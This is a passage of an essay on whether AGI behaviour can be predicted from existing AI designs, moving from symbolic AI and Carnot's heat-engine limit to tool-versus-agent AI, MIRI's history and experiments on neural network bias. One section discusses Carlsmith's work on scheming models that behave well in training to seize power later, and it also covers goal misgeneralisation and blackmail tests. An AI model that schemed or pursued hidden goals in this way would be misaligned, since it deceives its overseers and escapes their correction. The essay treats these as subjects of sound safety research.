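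Their evidence for "sufficient" came from twenty years of writing programs. The first chess programs counted as successes if they made legal moves with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years later ones were competing with serious amateurs. Other programs were beginning to handle language, interpret visual scenes and control robot arms. The evidence for "necessary" came from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps.

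Newell and Simon also cited the absence of specific rival theories as evidence. They judged behaviourism and Gestalt psychology too vague to show how a mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. But this is good evidence only if people have been looking for rivals. Neural networks were an obvious candidate, but few researchers were working on them in 1975, partly because of how people had read *Perceptrons*.

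The psychological evidence was also narrow, because it came from one species and largely from tasks that people can talk their way through. Someone working on a logic puzzle can describe each step, but hardly anyone can explain how they recognised a friend's face. Newell and Simon thought a system with limited resources could generally be treated as if it did one thing at a time. In the 1980s, neural network researchers pointed out that a neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, while people recognise a familiar object in about half a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do many things at once.

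Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which they said was still important although germs don't cause every disease. The comparison supports a weaker claim than theirs. Germ theory, as they stated it, is about *most* diseases and so allows exceptions, but their hypothesis was about any system with general intelligence and allowed none. They could have claimed only that symbol systems were a good place to look for intelligence, which the evidence from programs would have supported quite well.

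The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already attacked the assumptions behind symbolic AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people rely on practical know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write all of this down as facts and rules. An expert driver doesn't recite rules about when to change gear. Even if a theorist finds rules that fit the driver's behaviour, the driver isn't necessarily using them, just as a planet doesn't solve equations to stay in orbit. This was a good objection to the evidence from thinking aloud, but a weaker argument against machines in general, because a machine might acquire know-how without anyone writing it down.

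Rodney Brooks challenged the hypothesis in 1990 with robots built from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. Each layer connected sensors to motors, with no central store of symbols. One robot walked on six legs over rough ground, and another collected empty drink cans from offices. They showed that a machine can behave usefully in the real world without a symbolic model of it. They did not refute the "necessary" half of the hypothesis as Newell and Simon had stated it, because that half concerns *general* intelligence, which the robots lacked.

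Language models are a much stronger challenge because they can do so many different things. Whether they refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. If any physical pattern counts, a neural network running on a digital computer is a physical symbol system. Language models then don't refute the hypothesis, but it becomes nearly trivial. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* quotes David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who say that on this reading "sufficiency is a given", except to a dualist or a mystic, because such systems can carry out any computation.

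Newell and Simon's own definition is stricter. Expressions must stay the same until something explicitly changes them, and the system must be able to modify any expression in any way. A trained network fits this definition poorly, because many of its abilities share the same weights. If such a network has general intelligence, it seems to be a counterexample. But a language model can write out its intermediate steps and read them back, or write a program and run it. A system that includes those notes and programs fits the definition better than the network alone.

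So the "necessary" half is either doubtful or nearly empty, depending on how strictly we read it. The success of symbolic programs was evidence about what symbol systems can do, but it gave no evidence about the limits of other systems.

### Heat engines

In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot generalised from steam engines to all heat engines, and his conclusion still stands. He wanted to know whether engines could get more work from the same heat by using something other than steam, such as air. He found a limit on this work that applies whatever substance the engine uses.

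A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Its efficiency is the fraction of the heat that becomes work. A *reversible* engine can also run backwards, like an ideal refrigerator. It then uses the same amount of work to take back the heat it passed to the cold side and return the full original amount to the hot side.

Suppose the hot side is at 600 kelvin (327°C) and the cold side is at 300 kelvin (27°C). For every 100 joules of heat it takes in, a reversible engine does 50 joules of work. Now suppose an inventor has an engine that does 60 joules of work with the same heat. We could use 50 of those joules to run the reversible engine backwards:

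| | Heat on the hot side | Heat on the cold side | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor's engine | Falls by 100 | Rises by 40 | Produces 60 |
| Reversible engine, running backwards | Rises by 100 | Falls by 50 | Uses 50 |
| Both together | No change | Falls by 10 | 10 left over |

Together, the engines would turn 10 joules of heat from the cold side into work and change nothing else. A ship with such a pair could cross an ocean using only the heat in the seawater. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, so the inventor's engine is impossible.

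The same argument shows that no reversible engine can beat another, so they must all have the same efficiency between the same two temperatures. On the kelvin scale, it is:

$$\text{maximum efficiency}=1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}=1-\frac{300}{600}=50\%$$

Carnot himself wrongly thought that heat was a fluid that passes through an engine without being used up, like water through a mill. On that theory, the two engines would produce work from nothing, which he also considered impossible. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) replaced his theory with the second law and kept his conclusion.

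The argument is general because it doesn't depend on how the inventor's engine works. It uses only the heat and work going in and out, and a law that holds for every known physical process. Even a completely new mechanism can't beat the limit, because an engine that did could drive the reversible engine backwards and so break that law.

The argument applies only to heat engines. Human muscles turn roughly 20 to 25% of the chemical energy they use into work, while a heat engine running between body temperature and a cool room at 17°C could turn at most about 6% of its heat into work. Muscles can exceed this limit because they don't turn their fuel into heat first. Someone who had studied only steam engines might have concluded that animals couldn't be as efficient as they are.

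Like Carnot's limit, AIXI's bound covers every design because it depends only on inputs and outputs. But it has no equivalent of the second law behind it, and it changes with the choice of reference machine. By contrast, every reversible engine is 50% efficient when its hot reservoir is at twice the absolute temperature of its cold one, and an engineer can calculate that figure and see how far a real engine falls short of it.

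Even Carnot's limit describes ordinary engines poorly. To reach it, an engine would have to run infinitely slowly, so it would deliver no power. In 1975, Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn calculated the efficiency of an idealised engine running at maximum power, and their formula gives about 29% for the same two temperatures. It relies on extra assumptions about how fast heat flows into and out of the engine, so it is closer to practice but applies to fewer engines. Theorists who add limits on time and computing power to AIXI face a similar trade-off.

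### Utility maximisers in AI safety

In May 2012, a month after Muehlhauser's exchange with Wang, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, charged that Muehlhauser's institute had itself generalised from one class. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute seemed simply to assume that an AGI would be an agent with a central utility function. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives builds this assumption into its definition of AI.

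Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool", such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive anyone anywhere or try to make them accept its advice. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains it to the user. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually choose which of these the software did, and that a tool should be the default picture of AGI because nearly all existing software could run as one.

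Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought the point about tools was wrong but replied that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing. Yudkowsky answered it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that a tool and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside, since both would need a model of the world and a way of searching for plans. Displaying a plan is also harder than it sounds. If a user asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A program that instead chooses an explanation based on how it will affect the user is already choosing actions based on their effects on the world.

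Yudkowsky also rejected Karnofsky's claim that tools are the norm in software. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that shows them things, so they overestimate how common it is. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that utility maximisers are the norm, because the computer that controls a car's fuel acts on the world and still has no goals beyond the engine.

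In his reply, Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might be the best approach. He argued mainly that the idea was not obvious enough to make the institute negligent for failing to discuss it, and he didn't try to prove that AGI must be an agent.

Karnofsky later gave his own objection less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once taken experts' lack of concern about AI risk as a sign that they had strong counterarguments, and had thought the tool–agent distinction might be one. After getting to know the field, he decided that there was no established group of experts on the question. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make agents easier to build than tools, and that deep learning makes a system's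 reasoning hard to inspect. He still thought that tools had some potential.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more thorough case against the agent model. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that theorists had arrived at the model by abstracting from humans, the intelligent beings they knew. Researchers could now also look at how people develop AI and what it does. His 2019 report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists assumptions that make more sense for animals than for software. An animal exists continuously and learns from its own experience, whereas developers can start a program when they need it, train it on data from millions of cars, and copy what it has learned to other machines.

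Drexler proposed that general intelligence could consist of many AI services, including services that develop new services. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would end with each translation. Such a service can easily satisfy the axioms of rational choice. For example, a system that acts only once can't reveal inconsistent preferences.

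He also denied that a collection of rational services must behave like one rational agent. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the group's are circular, because a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A user can also ask one service to criticise another's plan, which is impossible if there is only one agent.

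Drexler wrote of the space of possible AI systems that "most of that space lies outside" rational-agent models. He gave no way of weighting the systems, so this claim about frequency has the same weakness as Salamon's claim about minds picked at random. His argument works better as a claim about existence, that highly capable systems need not be utility maximisers. He then needed a separate argument that people would choose to build services, which he based on ordinary engineering practice and on what customers want. He also accepted that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that such an agent might emerge unintentionally.

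Nate Soares, who led Yudkowsky's institute for several years, later told Drexler that dividing the work into services would not avoid the problem. Either the services would be too limited for the hardest tasks, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to raise all the old difficulties. His argument is a claim about what hard tasks require, and it needs evidence that nobody can divide them up in a safer way.

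Events since then have favoured parts of each view. A language model that only answers questions is much like Karnofsky's tool, and Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* restates his case with such models in mind. But if programmers can turn an agent into a tool by replacing "carry out" with "display", they can also do the reverse, and companies have done so. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system without human direction. Systems that do this are agents in Karnofsky's sense, but they are also doing bounded jobs for a customer, as Drexler expected. Neither job shows that a system has a utility function over the whole future.

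Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related criticism in a transcribed conversation with Yudkowsky. He said that Yudkowsky's early writings on self-improving AI had concentrated too much on one powerful abstraction. Yudkowsky has often compared his theory of rational thought to thermodynamics. In thermodynamics, Carnot's theory sets limits on what any engine can do, but it doesn't imply that most engines are reversible, or that engines become more nearly reversible as people improve them. Similarly, a theory of ideal agents can set limits on every mind without showing that capable minds will be close to the ideal.

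### How the institute's programme changed

When the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, its work assumed very little about how people would build AGI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems in Friendly AI, while a colleague developed "probabilistic metamathematics", a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. MIRI's 2014 research agenda covered similar topics, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

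As deep learning advanced, MIRI added a second research agenda in 2016, on what would go wrong if AGI resembled the machine learning of the day but was far more capable. Its problems included how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, and how to build a system that completes a task without pursuing it to extremes. MIRI continued its more abstract work alongside this agenda.

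In 2018, MIRI announced that it had begun new lines of research, which it would mostly keep private. Two years later, Soares wrote that this effort had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024, MIRI said that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would now prioritise persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. Its team working on the theory of agents left later that year.

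MIRI's stated reason for these changes was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, which could happen even if the early theory was correct. But the institute had hoped to work out how to build a safe AGI before anyone built a dangerous one, and its most general theorems didn't provide a way to build a safe AGI from neural networks.

MIRI kept its main conclusion when the technology changed, but its argument for that conclusion changed. Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier imagined programmers writing down a utility function and getting it wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue instead that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding the result, that training for success at difficult tasks produces systems that behave as if they want things, and that those wants will not be the ones the developers intended. These claims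 are about what training tends to produce, so experiments on trained networks can provide evidence for or against them in a way that theorems about ideal agents can't.

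## What do trained neural networks reveal about designs not yet built?

Experiments on trained networks can also supply a probability distribution over minds, which Salamon's claim about a random mind lacked. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network fits its data, so researchers can repeat it from different starting weights and count how often each kind of network results. People who expect current methods to produce AGI can study that distribution and ignore the rest of the design space.

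### Which functions do networks prefer?

Many functions can fit the same data, and a network's inductive bias determines which of them training is likely to find. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a very small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be set in 2^7 = 128 ways, and a function gives an output for each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network could express almost all of them.

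Valle Pérez and colleagues set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each setting produced. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all 2^128 possible functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely fitted a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the nth most common has 1/n of that probability. Over all 2^128 functions, this curve covers about 39 orders of magnitude, but that is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can directly confirm only about ten of them.

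The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their 128 outputs briefly. "Always off" is a simple function in this sense, and a random list of 128 outputs is not. Valle Pérez and colleagues explained this with a general bound on the probability of a function *f*:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

K(*f*) is roughly the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. The bound resembles AIXI's universal prior, but it is only an upper limit. Under it, complicated functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too.

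In practice, however, networks are trained, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD changes the odds of getting a particular set of labels. They typically trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different starting weights, stopped each one when it classified every training example correctly, and recorded how it labelled some new examples. They then estimated how often random weights that also fit the training data would produce the same labels.

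The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, datasets and versions of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, and SGD makes a smaller difference.

These early experiments used small tasks with two possible answers, and the estimates for random weights relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Later experiments gave conflicting results. One group drew random weights until the network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Another group used much more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often did at least as well as trained ones.

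Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing. Nobody could sample enough settings blindly, so they used an algorithm from physics. It wanders through the settings, avoids levels of accuracy that it has already visited often, and gradually estimates how many settings reach each level. These are their results for one network on new images of digits:

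| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Trained with SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap also shrank in most other cases, though in a few it grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. Training therefore seems to contribute a lot when data are scarce, and the architecture's bias matters relatively more as data increase. Pakman and colleagues warn that their networks differ from typical modern ones, whose weights can take any value.

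The preference for simple functions also depends on the design. Pakman and colleagues describe later work by Mingard's group in which networks in a "chaotic" regime, where tiny changes to the input can greatly change the output, had a weaker bias towards simplicity and generalised worse. We can make well-supported claims about how common a property is among trained networks, but the weighting behind those claims changes with the architecture, data and training method.

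### What can we infer by counting models?

AI safety researchers have made claims about how common certain traits are among trained models without measuring any weighting. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether a model might be a *schemer*, meaning one that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the probability at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a model on varied, long, real-world tasks, and the model consistently pursued goals, understood its own situation and was somewhat better than humans.

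One argument he considered was a *counting argument*. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, the premise of such an argument is that there are many more possible Xs than Ys, and the conclusion is that we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In this case, a model with almost any goal, such as paperclips or digits of pi, could have a reason to do well in training, because developers might otherwise change its goal. Far fewer goals would lead it to do well for the reasons its developers intended, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

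Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Suppose we train the seven-input network on 64 of its 128 possible inputs. 2^64 functions fit the training data, and only one gets all of the other 64 inputs right. If each function counted equally, the network would on average get only half of the new inputs right, as in the No Free Lunch theorem. Real networks do much better than this when the correct function is simple.

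Some who replied agreed that a strict counting argument is weak because it gives every goal the same weight. Carlsmith had relied more on a "hazy" version, on which scheming deserves serious attention because so many goals could lead to it and we don't know which of them training favours. Others defended counting but said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. If we count settings of the weights instead of functions, most settings produce simple functions, and counting correctly predicts that networks generalise.

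This is a good defence of counting as a method, but it undermines the simple argument that there are more schemers. We would need to know how much of the space of weights schemers occupy compared with other models that fit the same data. Nobody has measured this for a large model, and Pakman and colleagues needed about 300 hours of computing for a single estimate with one of their small networks. Even guessing is hard. Schemers might be more common because their final goals could be very simple, or rarer because they also have to work out what behaviour their developers want and when to stop producing it.

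Another reply was that overfitting is an unfair comparison, because people have spent decades finding methods that avoid it. This is partly right. Developers chose today's architectures and starting weights partly because they generalise well, and networks in the chaotic regime show that other choices can generalise worse. But developers have had much less practice at preventing scheming, so their success with overfitting is weak evidence that they will prevent scheming too.

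A model can also learn the wrong goal without scheming. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels equally well, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right". Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this much less common. We therefore can't identify a model's goal from good training performance alone, or by counting the goals that fit that performance.

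### Do different networks represent the world alike?

Findings about one network are more likely to hold for another if networks of different designs learn similar things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that the similarity increases as networks improve. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. According to the hypothesis, images and text are like these shadows, and networks trained on either are converging on the same statistical model of the world that the images and text come from.

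A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. Lists from different networks can have different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. Suppose we have 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For a picture of a husky, we find the ten other pictures whose representations in a vision model are most similar to it. We then find the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to the husky's caption. If two of the ten items are the same, the score for the husky is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all items:

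$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in the two models, and *n* is the number of items. Models with identical neighbours score 1, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01 here by chance.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training methods and data. Those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly. Language models that predicted text better also resembled vision models more, even though many had learned only from text. The highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity with major differences still to explain.

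"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks are also biased towards simple solutions, which narrows the remaining possibilities.

They also proved that networks would converge in an idealised world. Suppose it rains 20% of the time and someone has an umbrella up 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 2% of the time. If they actually occur together 8% of the time, that is four times as often as chance. Huh and colleagues considered *contrastive* learners, which learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and good enough training, such a learner's measure of similarity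 between two observations becomes, apart from a constant:

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

For rain and umbrellas, the logarithm is log₂ 4 = 2. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either, the probabilities would be the same for pictures and descriptions. A learner that saw only pictures would therefore arrive at the same similarities as one that read only descriptions.

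Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues gave the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They also said that specialised systems might not converge, and that robotics had not yet converged to the same extent. Some of the convergence might come from the people who build AI, because researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that run well on existing chips. If so, a design from outside that community might not converge with the others.

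### Tests of the convergence hypothesis

Several papers from 2026 dispute how much convergence there is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. If each representation contains thousands of numbers and only about a thousand items are compared, some patterns will match by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks is likely to be better by chance alone.

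Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance. After this correction, a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities among all items no longer rose systematically with model size. Its correlation with how well the language models predicted text fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

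That conclusion is also disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so the question of overall convergence is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they use near neighbours or all points.

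In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 items, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model might match a photo of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption to a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for one image–text pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so collection size doesn't explain the whole fall.

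Agreement between image and text models remained stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% of items instead of the ten closest. The models therefore agree on broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but not on the finer arrangement within them. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. The original upward trend did not continue among more recent language models when they were ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly continued on two older language benchmarks.

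Others are more impressed by the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, without having found a single underlying reality.

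For predicting new designs, why networks share that model matters more than whether it is accurate. If any successful learner must find it, future designs will too. If networks share it because they are similar and were trained on pictures and text that people made, a design like NARS might not find it. Comparisons with animal brains help distinguish these explanations, because evolution produced brains independently of AI research. Huh and colleagues cite substantial similarities between artificial networks and brains, but these may partly arise because people train networks on tasks that brains evolved to do, such as recognising objects.

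Agents need to represent the effects of their actions as well as recognise things. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence in models that represent such effects is still largely unexplored. So even if the hypothesis is right about images and text, it isn't yet a strong reason to expect different agents to plan alike.

### Do different architectures use the same mechanisms?

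Two networks can also agree about which inputs are similar but calculate this in different ways. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the calculations inside a trained network. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba, another kind of language model. A transformer can look back at each earlier word when it predicts the next one, while Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size.

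Despite this difference, the study found similar features in both models. It used *sparse autoencoders*, small extra networks that separate a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to the names of cities. It also found that the two models continue repeated patterns in "highly analogous" ways. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again later, both models use a similar mechanism, called an *induction circuit*, to predict "Lovelace".

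Text contains repeated patterns, so we should expect any good predictor of text to continue them somehow. The similarity between the two models' mechanisms is more informative, because the task doesn't obviously require it. But both models are neural networks that learned from text by gradient descent, so this is evidence that the mechanism survives a change of architecture, but not that it would appear in a system like NARS.

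How much two networks share also depends on which parts we compare. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1 to 5% of neurons matched across GPT-2 models with the same design but different random starting weights. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and studies that used sparse autoencoders instead found much more similarity across models. The review concluded that nobody yet knew how universal features are.

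### How well do researchers understand these networks?

A theory of how networks learn could explain which of these findings depend on the design. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory will be a "mechanics" of the learning process and that parts of it are already emerging. Its evidence includes simplified networks for which researchers can calculate the learning process exactly, and limiting cases such as infinitely wide or infinitely deep networks.

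In one of the simplest examples, a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second weight. It has to learn a pattern of strength *s*, which means that the product of the two weights must become *s*. If both weights start at the same small value *w* and training proceeds in very small steps, they change at the rate:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w\,(s-w^2)$$

Learning is slow at first because *w* is small, then speeds up, and slows again as *w*² approaches *s*. Suppose a network has a separate pair of weights for each of two patterns, one of strength 4 and one of strength 1, and all the weights start at 0.01. It will have half learned the stronger pattern after about 1.3 units of time and the weaker one after about 4.6. If we stop training halfway between these times, the network will have learned the stronger pattern almost perfectly and the weaker one hardly at all.

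In this example, the training method creates its own bias, which we can calculate. The example is an idealisation, like AIXI, but researchers can check how well its predictions hold by training real networks. Such a theory could eventually cover many unbuilt designs, as long as they learn by gradient descent. Developers can't yet use it to predict which goals a large model will learn. The paper's title is a prediction, and the networks that researchers can solve exactly are much simpler than commercial ones.

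### Will the next kind of system be different?

All of this may be of limited use if AGI comes from another kind of system. In two essays from 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that it probably will, and that the new system will work more like a human brain than a language model does. He thinks much of the brain, including the cortex, learns a model of the world from scratch during a person's life. Older parts, such as the brainstem, supply rewards for things like food and social approval, and the person plans actions they expect to be rewarding.

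Byrnes thinks this difference matters for safety. A language model often behaves in familiar human ways because it gets many of its habits by imitating human writing. A brain-like AGI would learn its behaviour mainly from rewards, and he expects it to be ruthless unless someone works out how to design rewards that make it care about people. He also thinks it might need so little computing power that it could overtake people soon after its inventors got it to work. If he is right, we will learn little about such a system by testing whether language models blackmail people, and the general arguments about planners will be more relevant.

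The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible without first reading much of the internet, but engineers may reach AGI in some other way before they discover how the brain does it.

LeCun also expects a different kind of system. He has argued that predicting words is a poor way to learn about the physical world, and that AI should learn largely from video and other sensory data. His proposed system predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail. It might predict that a dropped glass will break, but not where each piece will land. It uses these predictions to plan.

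One of his arguments against language models is that their errors accumulate. If each word has a 1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of 1,000 words will be right only about 0.004% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't apply to a model that can notice and correct its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. This work is hard to reconcile with the claim that errors always accumulate, though it doesn't show that language models learn about the physical world efficiently.

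Part of the case for scaling is that current methods have kept improving with more resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, each year, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply to about 11, which they round down to 10. If this continued until the end of the decade, developers would have the equivalent of about 1,000 times as much computing power as today. It is less certain how much more capable this would make AI, because scaling laws have predicted improvements well only over limited ranges, and some simple ones have failed.

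Huh and colleagues gave another reason to think scaling may be enough. If large networks converge on the same representation whatever their design, a new design might reach it sooner without learning anything fundamentally different. They added that methods can differ greatly in efficiency and that a successful method must still meet some general requirements. Their argument is weaker if image and text models share only broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues found.

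Genewein and colleagues list scaling, a new paradigm, AI that improves itself, and large groups of cooperating agents as possible routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence. They say that several could happen at once, and that current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade.

The change could also be gradual. According to Genewein and colleagues, past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small improvements, and less from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If future designs also change in small steps, researchers can repeat their experiments after each one, as they did for induction circuits in Mamba. A sudden change of the kind Byrnes expects would leave them much less time to check which conclusions still hold.

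## How much can be learned about possible designs by reasoning alone?

Researchers may have little time for experiments when a new kind of AI arrives, so how much they can work out beforehand matters. When Muehlhauser and Wang debated this in 2012, both accepted that nobody knew enough about AGI safety to draw firm conclusions. Muehlhauser saw this as a reason to do more safety research before building an AGI, while Wang saw it as a reason to go ahead and build one.

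### The case for building first

Wang argued that people can't prove, as they would a theorem, how a machine will behave in a world it has only partly seen. A household robot with exactly the goals its designers intended might still mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, because it had never come across that combination. Wang therefore thought that no one could guarantee the safety of an AI that works with insufficient knowledge and resources, even one with logic or probability theory built into its design. He expected people to learn how to bring up "baby AGIs" mostly by doing it.

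A theory can't provide guarantees, but it can still be useful. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, since the ground may have weaknesses they don't know about, but before they build it they still calculate how much weight it can bear.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, took a position between the two. They thought that proving an AGI friendly to humans would require a formal definition of friendliness and perhaps a formal description of the physical world, and nobody has either. They therefore looked for ways to improve the odds of friendliness. One was to develop AGI systems and AGI ethics together, revising both at each stage as new data came in.

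A staged approach only works if progress is slow enough for people to think between stages. Goertzel and Pitt argued that starting soon would help keep it slow, because the same ideas yield slower progress on slower computers. They acknowledged that this was a little ironic. If computers double in speed every two years, an experiment that takes 32 days now will take one day in ten years. Researchers who start now therefore have more time to understand each result before the next.

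But starting early also means that people will have better designs ready when fast computers arrive. The extra time helps only if people spend it on ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt themselves complained that researchers and funders paid little attention to the subject. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to police the world and stop anyone from building a more advanced AGI too early. Building the Nanny would require most of the technology whose risks it was meant to control, and they acknowledged that it might behave unpredictably.

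### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Learning by doing works only if people survive their mistakes. Muehlhauser asked Wang whether he would also want scientists to make the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier, on the principle that more research on every related topic brings more safety. Muehlhauser said he was only trying to understand the principle, not comparing the two fields in general. Wang replied that nobody had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow down.

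One commenter on the dialogue thought Wang's own view was a reason to slow down. If an AGI's character depends on its upbringing, and people often raise children badly, then trying to raise an AGI is dangerous. Wang's argument might show that safety research is a waste of money, but it doesn't show that capabilities research is wise. Another commenter replied that most children grow up to be ordinary people rather than tyrants. A third asked how dangerous an ordinary person would be with superhuman power.

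Even a small risk adds up if a mistake is final. If each new system had a hypothetical 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, and these risks were independent, the chance of getting through twenty systems without a disaster would be only about 36%. This is why learning from failures, which works well for aircraft because engineers can improve the next model after a crash, may not work for AGI.

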